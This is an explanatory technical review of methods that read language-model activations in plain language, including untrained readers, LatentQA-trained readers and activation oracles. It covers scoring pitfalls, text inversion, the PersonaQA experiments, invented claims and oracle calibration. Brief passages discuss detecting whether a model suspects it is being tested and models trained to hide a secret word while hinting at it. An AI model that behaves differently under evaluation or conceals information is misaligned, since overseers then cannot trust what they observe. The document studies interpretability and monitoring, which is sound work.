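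Strength is hardest to choose when the vector is not an ordinary activation. To find out what fine-tuning changed, researchers can subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's on the same text and read the difference. The Activation Difference Lens, a method by Minder and colleagues, gives such differences to an untrained reader and also adds them to the model's activations to show how its output changes. It needs separate tuning for each task, and Karvonen and colleagues say that tuning the strength takes about 100 runs. Their oracle takes the same differences as input without any tuning.

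Although convenient, rescaling gives a tiny difference as much weight as a large one. If fine-tuning barely changed the model, the difference could be mostly noise, and the oracle would receive that noise at full strength. Researchers should therefore also report the difference's original length.

### Counting a hit at any layer

In their fact-extraction tests, Ghandeharioun and colleagues counted a reading as correct if any injection layer gave the answer. This fits their question of whether the information can be decoded at all, but it also gives an uninformative activation many chances to produce the correct answer.

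Suppose that a reader which has learned nothing from the activation mentions some sport in one of every ten runs, and that there are five equally likely sports. Each run then has a 2% chance of naming the right one. With $n$ independent runs and a chance $p$ of a lucky hit in each, the chance of at least one hit is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If a reading counts as correct when any layer gives the right answer, a reader that is right 2% of the time at each layer would score about 48% across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B ($1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$), assuming the layers are independent. Searching every pair of source and injection layers, as in the test on two-step questions, is even riskier. With Vicuna 13B's 1,600 pairs, a 0.1% chance per pair would give a score of about 80%.

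The layers in a real run are not independent, because neighbouring layers often give similar readings. If the 32 layers behaved like eight independent tries, the 2% chance on each try would add up to only a 15% chance overall. The true inflation depends on the reader and the task, so it has to be measured for each combination.

Li and colleagues first scored an untrained reader by the any-layer rule, averaged over source layers 1 to 15. They then took the activation only from layer 15 and inserted it only at the first layer. For comparison, the table also gives their scores for a reader trained with LatentQA, which always gets a single try.

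| Task | Untrained, any injection layer | Untrained, one layer pair | Trained, average of source layers 1–15 | Trained, source layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Country of a food | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Athlete's position | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Company behind a product | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
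| Constellation of a star | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

On athletes' sports, the untrained reader's score falls from 0.73 to 0.16. (The paper elsewhere gives 0.22 for what looks like the same setting.) Lucky hits probably don't explain the whole drop. The second test also fixed the source layer, and putting a layer-15 activation into the first layer is a poor choice for an untrained reader, so a well-chosen pair of layers would probably have scored higher. A fair score for this reader therefore lies somewhere between 0.16 and 0.73.

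A second experiment suggests that some correct answers under the any-layer rule are lucky guesses. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on biographies of invented people whose attributes they had shuffled at random, so a reader couldn't infer them from the names. Under the any-layer rule, the untrained reader found the favourite sport in 24% of cases and the favourite board game in 27%. The trained reader, with its single try, got 8% and 1%. For favourite foods and drinks, the untrained reader scored 0% and 1%. Li and colleagues suggest that common sports and board games are few enough that some of the 32 outputs can name the right one by chance. When the attributes were made-up words, which no reader would produce by chance, the untrained reader scored 0% on every attribute.

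Even a genuine hit under this rule is of limited use. A researcher who doesn't already know what the activation encodes gets 32 readings, possibly all different, and has no way to tell which one is right.

The untrained reader's scores also changed when Li and colleagues reran the experiment with updated code that executed the runs one after another instead of in parallel. The average over the six tasks rose from 0.38 to 0.49, and the score for sports rose from 0.73 to 0.86. They attribute this to non-determinism and conclude that the method is often inconsistent. But all six scores went up, and random variation would usually raise some and lower others, so an unnoticed difference between the two versions of the code seems at least as likely an explanation.

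The same arithmetic applies to searching over tokens. To detect whether a model suspects that it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read 50 random tokens of its replies and flag the transcript if any reading mentions a test. If 1% of readings did so by mistake, the rule would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts. They call the rule arbitrary, but when they applied it to 50 ordinary coding transcripts, it flagged only two, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. This check makes the rule usable because it shows how often 50 readings produce a hit when there should be nothing to find.

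### Fixing the settings and adding controls

The first remedy is to choose the prompt, layers and strength before looking at the readings that matter. Where possible, researchers should choose them on separate examples with known answers, as Karvonen and colleagues did with their two questions. If they must search over settings, they should report every try, because a name that appears at 20 of 32 injection layers is much stronger evidence than a name that appears at one, and "the name appeared" could describe either.

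Asking the same question in several wordings shows how much the answer depends on the phrasing. At least one wording should leave out the suspected answer, and another should name a wrong one. If an oracle is as likely to answer yes when asked whether the user is Korean as when asked whether the user is Russian, a yes to the second question is no evidence that the user is Russian.

Control activations test whether the reading depends on the activation at all. The simplest control is a random vector of the same length. If the reader gives the same answer for it, the answer came from the prompt or the reader's default tendencies. But a random vector is unlike the activations a model produces, so the reader may respond with nonsense that is easy to tell apart from a real reading. An activation from another text, taken at the same layer, is a harder control because the reader can process it normally.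 In training, Bauer and colleagues rewarded an oracle if its answer changed when the activations were swapped for ones from a meaningfully different context. The control and the real activation must have the same rule for success and the same number of tries.

The strictest control in the benchmark gives the oracle activations from identical tokens that followed different earlier texts, and checks whether its answers differ in a meaningful way. An oracle that only recognises the tokens would give the same answer for both, so a difference has to come from what attention carried into those activations from the earlier text.

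## Does the reading report the model, its input or the reader's own knowledge?

A reading can depend on the activation, and even be correct, without revealing anything about what the inspected model knows. In the earlier example, the source prompt doesn't give Alice's country of origin, so a correct answer of "Norway" could come from what the inspected model has learned or from the reader's own knowledge. If the prompt does mention that Alice grew up in Norway, the reader may instead be repeating the prompt.

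The reading is "Norway" in every case, so a correct score doesn't show where it came from. Li and colleagues ran experiments to separate these sources, using an untrained Patchscope and a reader trained with LatentQA. They found little sign that either reader was reporting the inspected model's own knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues later got a more positive result with activation oracles.

### Answering from the text alone

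The first experiment used six fact-extraction tasks, such as naming a country's currency, on which earlier papers had tested these readers. Li and colleagues gave a model the source prompt as text, followed by the question, but did not give it the activations. If a task requires information from inside the inspected model, a model without the activations should do worse than one with them.

On average, the text-only model did at least as well as the trained reader. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in every role, both averaged 0.64, and the untrained reader averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the text-only model averaged 0.68, the trained reader 0.61 and the untrained reader 0.27.

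The table shows the Llama scores by task. The last column is from a second experiment, in which the model answered from text reconstructed from activations.

| Task | Trained reader | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
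| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues conclude that neither reader outperforms the text-only model. That is true of the averages, but the trained reader did significantly better on both questions about athletes. Those two tasks contain about two thirds of the examples. If every example counted equally, the trained reader would lead by roughly 0.71 to 0.66.

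Some of that lead may come from the format, because an answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. An ordinary chat model often writes 20 tokens before it answers, while the trained reader had learned to answer questions briefly.

### Text inversion

The text-only model had the source prompt in front of it, which a reader doesn't. A reader could do the same thing only if the activations contain enough of the text to recover it. Answering a question from text recovered in this way is called text inversion. Li and colleagues tested whether it is possible in three steps:

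1. They trained a separate model to reconstruct a text from its layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a collection of web text.
2. They used it to reconstruct the source prompts of the six tasks, which it had not trained on.
3. They gave the reconstructed text and the question to a model that received no activations.

Reconstruction from the activations of every token was almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. The answers based on it were as good as or better than the trained reader's on four of the six tasks, and worse on the two about athletes.

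The size of the gap depends on which model answers the questions. The scores in the table come from ordinary Llama. Li and colleagues also tested a version they had trained on the LatentQA questions with text in place of activations, which is arguably a closer match to the trained reader. That version averaged 0.54, largely because it got only 39% of sports right.

A single activation contains much less of the text. The best reconstructions from one activation scored 13 on BLEU. They usually kept the sentence structure but changed the details. A text about moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005 became one about moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005, and the sister of Percy and Eric Snow became the sister of Michael and Joe Swan.

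Answers from these poor reconstructions were still right 49% of the time for sports and 44% for currencies, but only 5% for constellations. This may be because replacing one basketball player with another leaves the sport unchanged, whereas replacing one star with another usually changes the constellation. The untrained reader, which also receives a single activation, did better on constellations and on both athlete tasks. It did worse on currencies and products, even though its answer counted as correct if any injection layer produced it.

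So text inversion could account for most of the trained reader's success on these tasks and part of the untrained reader's. The experiment doesn't show that either reader works this way, because a different model was trained to do the inversion and nobody observed how the readers arrived at their answers.

### Why a tie is weak evidence against a reader

In the main comparison, the inspected model, the reader and the text-only model were all built from the same model. If Llama has stored the fact that Thailand uses the baht, a perfectly faithful reading of its activations will produce "baht", and Llama will also output "baht" when it gets the question as text. A perfect reader would therefore tie with the text-only model, and so would a reader that only recovers the input text and answers from its own stored facts.

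The benchmark can't show whether a reader has access to privileged information, however good the reader is, because the model states the tested facts when asked.

Readings can still be informative despite this result. A correct answer on these tasks shows that information about the input was still present at a particular layer and position, which can't be learned from the text alone. The result also doesn't apply to a reading that contains something absent from the text, if the reader couldn't have known or guessed it. To test for such readings, Li and colleagues needed facts that only the inspected model had learned.

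### PersonaQA: facts about invented people

Li and colleagues made up 72 people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other language models then wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews about each person, and the researchers fine-tuned the inspected model on these texts. The dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions:

| | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
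|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mohammad Aziz | Mohammad Aziz | Gravos Brixuna |
| Country | Pakistan | France | Veloria |
| Favourite drink | Kashmiri chai | Pisco sour | High Mountain Martini |
| Favourite sport | Cricket | Skiing | Zephyrball |
| Favourite board game | Scrabble | Ticket to Ride | Lexical Read |

In the original version, a reader can often guess the attributes from the name. Shuffling the attributes among the people removes that clue. The fantasy version also invents the attributes, so a reader can almost never guess them correctly by luck.

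The source prompt was "My name is" followed by the name. The reader then had to complete a phrase such as "The country of origin for x". Neither reader had been trained on the invented people.

On the original version, the trained reader named the right country 72% of the time with Llama, compared with 36% for a text-only model. With Ministral, the scores were 100% and 3%. But on the shuffled version, the trained reader's score fell to 3% for Llama and 1% for Ministral, so its high scores on the original version are not good evidence that it was reporting what the inspected model had learned. The text-only Ministral apparently did badly on the original version because it tended to refuse or to chat past the 20-token limit. Beating a text-only baseline is therefore weak evidence about what a reader reports if the baseline fails because of the format of its answers.

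The untrained reader scored 24% on shuffled sports and 27% on board games. To check whether luck could explain these scores, Li and colleagues gave a text-only Llama the same number of tries, 32 per question, and it scored 19% on both.

To see what the trained reader output when it was wrong, they also took activations from the model trained on the shuffled facts and scored the readings against the original facts. The reader's answers for the country matched the original facts 94% of the time. The inspected model had learned that Mohammad Aziz comes from France, but the reader's answer was nearly always the country one would guess from his name.

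Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the reader relies on its own knowledge. But the reader could also be reporting the activation correctly. The inspected model started out as an ordinary Llama, so it probably already associated the name with Pakistan before it learned anything about France, and the activation at the name may still encode that association. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because the inspected model and the reader had the same stereotypes to begin with.

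### Why did both readers score zero on the fantasy version?

Both readers scored 0% on every fantasy attribute when reading the inspected model's activations, even though that model had learned most of these facts. It completed phrases such as "Gravos Brixuna is from" correctly 86% of the time for countries and between 50% and 92% of the time for the other attributes.

One possible reason is that the facts weren't in those activations, in which case even a perfect reader would also score zero. A model can store a fact in its weights and retrieve it only when the text makes it relevant, and "My name is Gravos Brixuna" doesn't make a favourite sport relevant.

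Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contained the facts by building a larger fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible values per attribute. They trained linear probes on the activations for 160 people and tested them on the other 40. The probes were right between 18% and 38% of the time. Guessing among ten equally common values would be right 10% of the time, so the activations may have contained some of this information, but the evidence is weak because the test included only 40 people.

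The other possible reason is that the readers lacked the vocabulary. To answer correctly, a reader would have to write "Zephyrball", a word it had never processed, from a vector that might represent the sport in a way only the inspected model had learned. The score of zero shows that these readers can't be relied on to reveal facts that are new to them. But it is weaker evidence that they answer from their own knowledge, since they had no knowledge of these people.

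### When only the reader has learned the facts

In the next two experiments, Li and colleagues gave the reader the missing knowledge by fine-tuning it on texts about some of the 200 people. They then used it either directly as a Patchscope or after further training with LatentQA. The inspected model had also learned about the people in the first experiment, but in the second it was an ordinary Llama that had not been trained on any text about them.

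| Attribute | Patchscope, both models learned | Patchscope, only reader learned | LatentQA, both models learned | LatentQA, only reader learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Food | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Music genre | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Sport | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Board game | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

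Li and colleagues argue that a faithful reader should score zero when the inspected model has not learned the facts, so these readers must be supplying answers of their own. The scores support this conclusion because, on average, both readers did slightly better when the model had not learned the facts than when it had, so what it had learned apparently contributed nothing.

Guessing could produce these scores even if the stronger claim, that the readers recalled what they had learned about each person, were false. A reader trained on the fantasy texts has learned the ten or so sports in them, and naming one at random gives at least a 10% chance of being right. If some values are more common than others, always naming the most common one does better. The Patchscope also counted as correct if any injection layer gave the right answer, and five independent guesses among ten values would include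 the right one 41% of the time.

If the reader had been recalling facts from its training texts, it should have scored higher. When asked directly about people in those texts, it gave the right sport 97% of the time, but with LatentQA training it scored only 26% on sports in the second experiment. It isn't clear whether that experiment used people from the training texts. The first experiment didn't, and if the second didn't either, the reader had no facts about those people to recall.

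The second experiment therefore shows that a reader can generate specific facts that the inspected model could not have supplied. Measuring how often the reader recalls these facts rather than guessing would require a baseline for the most common value, which Li and colleagues don't report.

### A case where the answer did come from the inspected model

One of Li and colleagues' additional tests gives a more positive result, though they put little weight on it. The source prompt listed a person's shuffled attributes and ended with "Their name is". The reader had to give the name, which did not appear in the text.

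When both models had learned only the original facts, no part of the right name appeared in readings from the 12 layers reported, 20 to 31. When the inspected model had learned the shuffled facts and the reader only the original ones, part of the name appeared in up to 14% of the readings, mostly those from the last few layers. The reader had never learned which name belonged to these attributes, and the results from the first pair show that it couldn't guess, so that part of the name must have come from the inspected model.

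The result is modest. The researchers inserted each activation at the same layer it came from, so the reader mostly finished a computation that the inspected model had nearly completed, and the full name never appeared. Li and colleagues note that the logit lens would be a simpler way to read the word a model is about to write. But the test shows that a reading can report the inspected model's knowledge when neither the text nor the reader could supply it. The test also takes its reading while the inspected model is retrieving the fact, which a test using "My name is Gravos Brixuna" does not.

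### Can activation oracles recover fine-tuned facts?

Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version of PersonaQA from Li and colleagues' description, because the original dataset wasn't public. Their version has 100 people and 50,000 texts. They fine-tuned four inspected models on it and gave the fine-tuned models' activations to oracles that had been trained only on the original versions of those models. The source prompt was again "My name is" followed by the person's name. The oracle received the activations of the whole prompt and a question such as "What is this person's favorite food?"

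The oracles were right about 14% of the time on the three open models, compared with about 5% for untrained readers. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. Li and colleagues' trained reader had averaged between 3% and 4% across the six attributes on their shuffled version.

The two papers differ in several ways that could matter:

- Training data. Li and colleagues' reader trained only on LatentQA. On the open models, the oracles improved as Karvonen and colleagues added classification and context prediction. On Haiku, though, every training mixture did about equally well, so the extra data can't explain the highest score.
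- Injection. The oracles for open models add the activation to the placeholder's own, while Li and colleagues' reader replaces it. But the Haiku oracle also replaces it and did best of all, so adding isn't essential.
- Form of the question. The oracles got a question, as in much of their training, while Li and colleagues' readers had to complete a phrase. Karvonen and colleagues also accepted some alternative answers, such as "USA" for "United States".
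- Fine-tuning of the inspected model. Karvonen and colleagues taught it to write a whole biography or interview straight after a message containing only a name. That may have encouraged the model to retrieve a person's attributes as soon as it processed the name, which is where the oracle needs them.

Nobody has varied these four factors one at a time, and the inspected models also differed. The question format and the fine-tuning seem the most likely explanations for Haiku's score, but this is a guess.

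The 14% figure also needs a better control. An untrained reader often fails to give a usable answer, so an oracle could beat it by naming a common food or sport every time. A more informative comparison would give the same oracle the same questions with activations from the original model, which never learned about these people. Any improvement over that score would have to come from the fine-tuning.

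A yes/no version of the test is more convincing because half the correct answers are yes, so an oracle that always gives the same answer would score 50%. The full oracles scored clearly higher than both untrained readers and readers trained only on LatentQA for all four models. For Llama and Qwen, they also scored higher than the fine-tuned models themselves, which answered more than 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such brittle knowledge isn't robustly encoded in the activations, which would also limit what any reader could find there.

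The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Karvonen and colleagues claim that oracles can recover fine-tuned facts that are absent from the text, and they kept that claim in the ICML 2026 version. Li and colleagues claim that readers often fail to recover such facts and answer anyway. An oracle that recovers 14% of the facts and answers wrongly for most of the rest would fit both claims. Neither result shows access to privileged information in the strict sense, because the fine-tuned models state most of these facts when asked an open question. Models trained to keep a word secret provide a stricter test.

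### Later work on text inversion

In a forum post from March 2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda reported that text inversion was also a problem for oracles. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, attributes many of the released Qwen3 oracles' apparent successes to text inversion. Because oracles train mostly on context prediction, they can decode and paraphrase the nearby text. The paper adds that an oracle is a capable language model and can sometimes answer without the activation. Li and colleagues replied under the post that they had already tested for both problems.

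Bauer and colleagues treated text inversion as a fault to train against, so they wanted training questions that are hard to answer from the text. They call this principle targetedness and pair it with solvability, which means that the activations should contain the answer.

Early in the project, Bauer and colleagues also trained a control model that received all the text up to the chosen point but no activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, though they mention this only in a footnote and say they are too uncertain about it to offer it as strong evidence. If the result held on every task, they argue, oracles would still be useful for finding out whether a specific activation contains some information, or for auditing a different model. But they would have no advantage for monitoring, since one could give the text to a copy of the model instead.

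A text-only control that is a copy of the inspected model computes the same activations when it processes the same text. It therefore has indirect access to everything the oracle receives, so a tie between the two doesn't prove that the oracle was only recovering the text.

Following their advice to supply at least 20 activations makes it harder to tell whether a reading reflects the model, its input or the reader's own knowledge. Oracles invent fewer details when they receive more activations, but Li and colleagues' reconstructions of the input also went from poor to almost perfect when the reader received every activation instead of one. The original oracle did well with 50 activations when asked why Qwen was about to abandon a line of reasoning, but this could reflect information beyond the text or just the oracle's practice at answering questions.

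Asking the inspected model directly sometimes works as well as reading its activations. Karvonen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B describe the film *Her*, and it got three of 14 details wrong. An oracle that read the activations flagged three statements as doubtful, two of which were among the errors. Asking Qwen follow-up questions about its own statements worked about as well. This was a single informal example, but it shows why any claim about privileged information needs a comparison with ordinary prompting.

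### Tests that separate the sources

The clearest test uses a source prompt that doesn't contain the answer and two models that disagree about it. Suppose researchers train the inspected model on texts in which Alice comes from Norway, and the reader on texts in which she comes from Kenya. They then read an activation from "My name is Alice":

| Reading | Most likely source |
|---|---|
| "Norway" | The inspected model |
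| "Kenya" | The reader |
| Some other country | A guess |

Li and colleagues propose a version that requires no invented facts. Researchers would collect inputs on which two existing models give different answers, then check whether the reader switches to the inspected model's answer when given that model's activation. They also suggest using events that happened after the reader's training data ends but before the inspected model's does.

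The two models must encode different facts but be similar enough for one to read the other's activations. Models from different families are more likely to differ in this way, but reading across families usually works less well, and *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) finds it especially difficult for precise facts. Fine-tuning two copies of one model differently avoids most of this problem. The invented facts should use familiar words, as in the shuffled version of PersonaQA, so that unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. Researchers should also confirm with a probe that the activation contains the fact, since a score of zero is otherwise hard to interpret.

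An easier control runs the same source prompt through the inspected model and a copy that never learned the fact, then uses the same reader on both sets of activations. If "Norway" appears much more often with the inspected model's activations, the difference must come from what that model learned. This works even if the reader has learned a lot about Alice, because that affects both runs equally.

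*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* similarly rules out the text as a source of the answer, using models that have learned a secret word. The inspected model writes controlled, uninformative text in one condition and answers an unrelated request in another. Oracles trained on top of a model that had learned a secret word very rarely recovered that word, even though they started from that model's weights. This main finding complicates Li and colleagues' view that a reader may need the same knowledge as the model it inspects.

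Text-only and inversion baselines are still necessary when researchers can't control what the models know. The comparison is fair only if the baseline gets the same number of tries, the same limit on answer length and similar practice at answering questions. Ministral's 3% on the original PersonaQA and Llama's 39% on sports after LatentQA training show how much a baseline's score can vary for reasons unrelated to the activations.

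*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses a reader that never receives the question. A reader that does receive it has to extract information and answer at the same time, which makes it hard to separate what the activation encoded from the reader's own knowledge. Instead, a trained adapter turns the last token's activation into several vectors that the reader can process like words, and the reader writes out what they encode. The reader can still add details of its own, as natural language autoencoders do, and a model that later answers questions from the text may fill gaps from its own knowledge. But a researcher who wants to know Alice's country can first check whether the text mentions Norway.

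## How often is a reading false, and can false claims be recognised?

A reading can draw on the activation and still contain invented details. In readings from an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly a third of the general claims about the input text were false, as were roughly three quarters of the specific ones. Some signs indicate that a claim is more likely to be true, and an oracle's answers are much more reliable if the researcher keeps only those it repeats over many attempts. But researchers could measure accuracy only where they knew the right answer, mostly for facts about the input text, so the error rate for claims about what the model is thinking is unknown.

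### Why a vague activation gives a specific reading

The Opus 4.6 reader generated the false claim that a text on Korean history referred to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The claim was a plausible guess, because these annals are the best-known source of their kind.

If an activation encodes only that the text is about Joseon records, the model generating the reading still has to produce a name once it has written "the text refers to the". Its general knowledge makes several names plausible. It generates one of them, and the finished sentence doesn't show that others were almost as likely.

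Even a reader that extracted everything in the activation would make such errors. Suppose the activation leaves several possible names with probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots$, and the reader picks each name with exactly that probability. The chance that it picks the right one is

$$\sum_i p_i^2.$$

If the activation makes one theme 95% likely, the reader gets the theme right at least 90% of the time. If it leaves five names equally likely, the reader picks the right one 20% of the time. The reader could avoid giving a wrong name by writing "some Joseon source", but its training does little to encourage this.

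The warm start even encourages specific details. Claude could see the text when it wrote the descriptions, and its instructions suggested including examples. The reader has to imitate these descriptions from a single vector. If a description includes a quotation that the vector doesn't contain, the reader can at most learn to make up a plausible one.

Probe results suggest that single activations contain more about a text's theme than about its details. Dingeto trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and corrected their accuracy for guessing. The probes scored about 18% on the text's general meaning and about 6% on specific facts. The activations must contain some details, since the model's next-token predictions reflect them.

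In an example from Lek and colleagues, a reader fills such a gap. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The reading correctly describes a clause that gives someone's real name, but then gives three wrong names: Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. The last two sound a little like "Grizzell", so the activation may have encoded the end of the surname.

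### How many claims are false?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 pick out the claims in each reading that could be checked against the input text. Haiku then judged whether each claim was true, how specific it was and whether it was at least related to the text. For the Korean text, a thematic claim might be that it concerns Joseon historical records, and a claim about a named entity might be that it mentions someone called Jungjong. The most specific claims were about details such as supposed quotations.

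About 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The group that ran the false-start experiment quotes these figures for comparison with its own readers, which were much less accurate. Haiku put some claims in the wrong category, so the small difference between named entities and details may not mean much. Most of the false claims were related to the text in some way, like the one about the *Sillok*.

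The released readers for open models seem to do worse. Lek and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compare each claim with the source text. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support, and the share of each reading's tokens in those claims. The last column is for readers trained with Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative to ordinary reconstruction.

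| Inspected model | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Share of tokens | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 74.8% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 67.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 55.4% | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 56.9% | not tested |

These percentages probably overstate how many claims are false. Readings often predict how a text will continue, and the text up to that point may neither support nor contradict the prediction. The judging model, the texts and the definition of an error differ from those in the Opus 4.6 analysis, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

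Readings with this many unsupported claims can still be informative. Given only a reading from one of the four released NLAs, the judging model picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. It may be able to do this from the theme alone, which a reading can convey even if most of its sentences are wrong.

### Signs that a claim is true

Judging by the truth rates, general claims seem to deserve more trust than specific ones. Anthropic's researchers follow this approach, reading for themes rather than individual claims. However, a general claim is also easier to get right by luck. "The text is a formal historical account" is true of many texts, so a reader could often be right about it without getting much from the activation. A researcher could measure this by checking the same claims against unrelated texts and counting how many are still true.

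Preferring general claims can also reward uninformative answers. When Bauer and colleagues replaced their oracle's training questions, invented details at first became more common. They attribute this to the oracle giving more specific answers, which a judge could more easily find wrong. A low error rate therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how specific the answers are.

A second sign that a claim is true is that it recurs across readings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated a reading at each of the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the first nine readings repeated each claim from the final one. Repeated claims were more likely to be true. This makes sense if the reader produces false details at random, because it would then be unlikely to produce the same one at several tokens.

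But some inventions aren't random. If ten neighbouring activations all encode Joseon history, a reader could guess the *Sillok* from each of them. Themes also recur more easily than details and are more often true, so repeated claims may be more reliable partly because they are more general. Comparing repeated and unrepeated claims of the same type would show how much repetition itself matters. A lack of repetition is also weak evidence against a claim about something that happens at only one token.

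The rise in reconstruction error when a claim is deleted is a third, weaker sign of whether the claim is true. On average, deleting a true claim from an Opus 4.6 reading increased the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text increased it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Both patterns were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

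Šekrst and Geld argue that the second pattern shows the test responding to closeness instead of truth, since a test of truth would treat all false claims alike. The pattern would also be expected if related false claims carry some true information. For example, "The text refers to the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*" conveys that the text is about Joseon history, and deleting the sentence removes that information too. On either explanation, the test can't separate the false name from the true theme.

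In the Claude models, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, though one might expect readings to become more accurate if true claims help reconstruction more. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction training doesn't directly encourage false claims, but the training evidently doesn't remove them either.

The reconstruction score is especially unreliable when a person or training process searches for false claims that score well. Dingeto tested this with a reader for Pythia-160M, a very small model. He replaced a true word in a reading with one absent from the text, choosing the replacement that scored best. This removed about 87% of the penalty that a false word would otherwise receive.

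### Checking a reading with another method

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared readings with the features of a sparse autoencoder and generally found strong agreement, even though the same readings contained many false claims about the text. Features tend to capture broad concepts, so this agreement supports a reading's theme but can't confirm its details. For example, an active feature for Korean history would be equally consistent with the claim that the text is about Joseon records and the claim that it cites the *Sillok*.

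A probe trained to detect one specific fact can be a more accurate test. It takes the activation itself as input, so the wording of the reading can't affect its result. In Dingeto's experiments with Pythia-160M, a probe tested claims about which words had occurred in the recent text. It scored a true claim above a false one 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With the false words chosen to fool the reconstructor, this fell to 51%.

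Dingeto got much better results by changing the inspected model. During further training, he added small classifiers that had to recognise chosen words from the model's activations, which pushed the model to keep those words easy to read. A new probe then ranked true claims above false ones 96% of the time, and above the chosen falsehoods 95% of the time. The changed model had no advantage over the ordinary one for words he had not included in this training.

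This is a promising way to check claims about content that researchers know they will care about. It is less useful for unexpected findings, because someone has to choose the content in advance and train the inspected model to keep it readable.

### Oracles can build an answer around the question

An activation oracle faces the same gaps as an NLA, but the question indicates what kind of answer is needed. For the conversation about bypassing electronic locks, the oracle's output was that users choose "C4YOURSELF" so that it will be "sticky" in their minds.

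The reply is phrased as an explanation but has nothing to do with locks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find such errors harder to interpret than those of an NLA, because an oracle can base a false answer on the cue in the question.

The cue is easier to see when the right answer is one word. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without writing it. One question was "What is the secret word in this text?" Almost none of the wrong answers named any of the 20 possible words. The oracles instead wrote words like "secret", "password" or "yes", often taken from the question, or wrote nothing.

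### Does an oracle's confidence predict its errors?

False answers would do less harm if the oracle gave them low confidence. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer even when confidence is low, and they name the lack of calibration as a main limitation. If an oracle were well calibrated, answers given 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time.

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of getting such a score from four oracles for Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They combined the 20 secret words with 100 messages to the inspected model and three questions to the oracle, which gave 6,000 cases per oracle. The oracle received only activations, and the inspected model never wrote its secret word. Without the activations, no method could have been right more than one time in 20.

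The table gives the range across the four oracles. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. An AUC of 0.5 means the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

| Source of the confidence score | Right answers | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oracle writes a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |
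| Probability of the label "very high" when asked for its confidence | 22–43% | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 22–43% | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Relative probability of each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |

Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number doesn't help identify false answers. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher numbers on average when it was wrong. In one pair of cases, the Qwen oracle reported 100% confidence in both a right and a wrong answer, but agreement among 20 samples was 75% for the right answer and 10% for the wrong one.

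Scoring a fixed list of candidates works best, and it also makes the oracle more accurate because it excludes generic words such as "secret", which take probability away from the right answer in free text. When the free-text answer was wrong, scoring candidates still identified the secret word in a third to a half of cases, so a wrong free-text answer doesn't show that the oracle got nothing from the activation. When candidates were scored, the more confident half of each oracle's answers was right at least 90% of the time.

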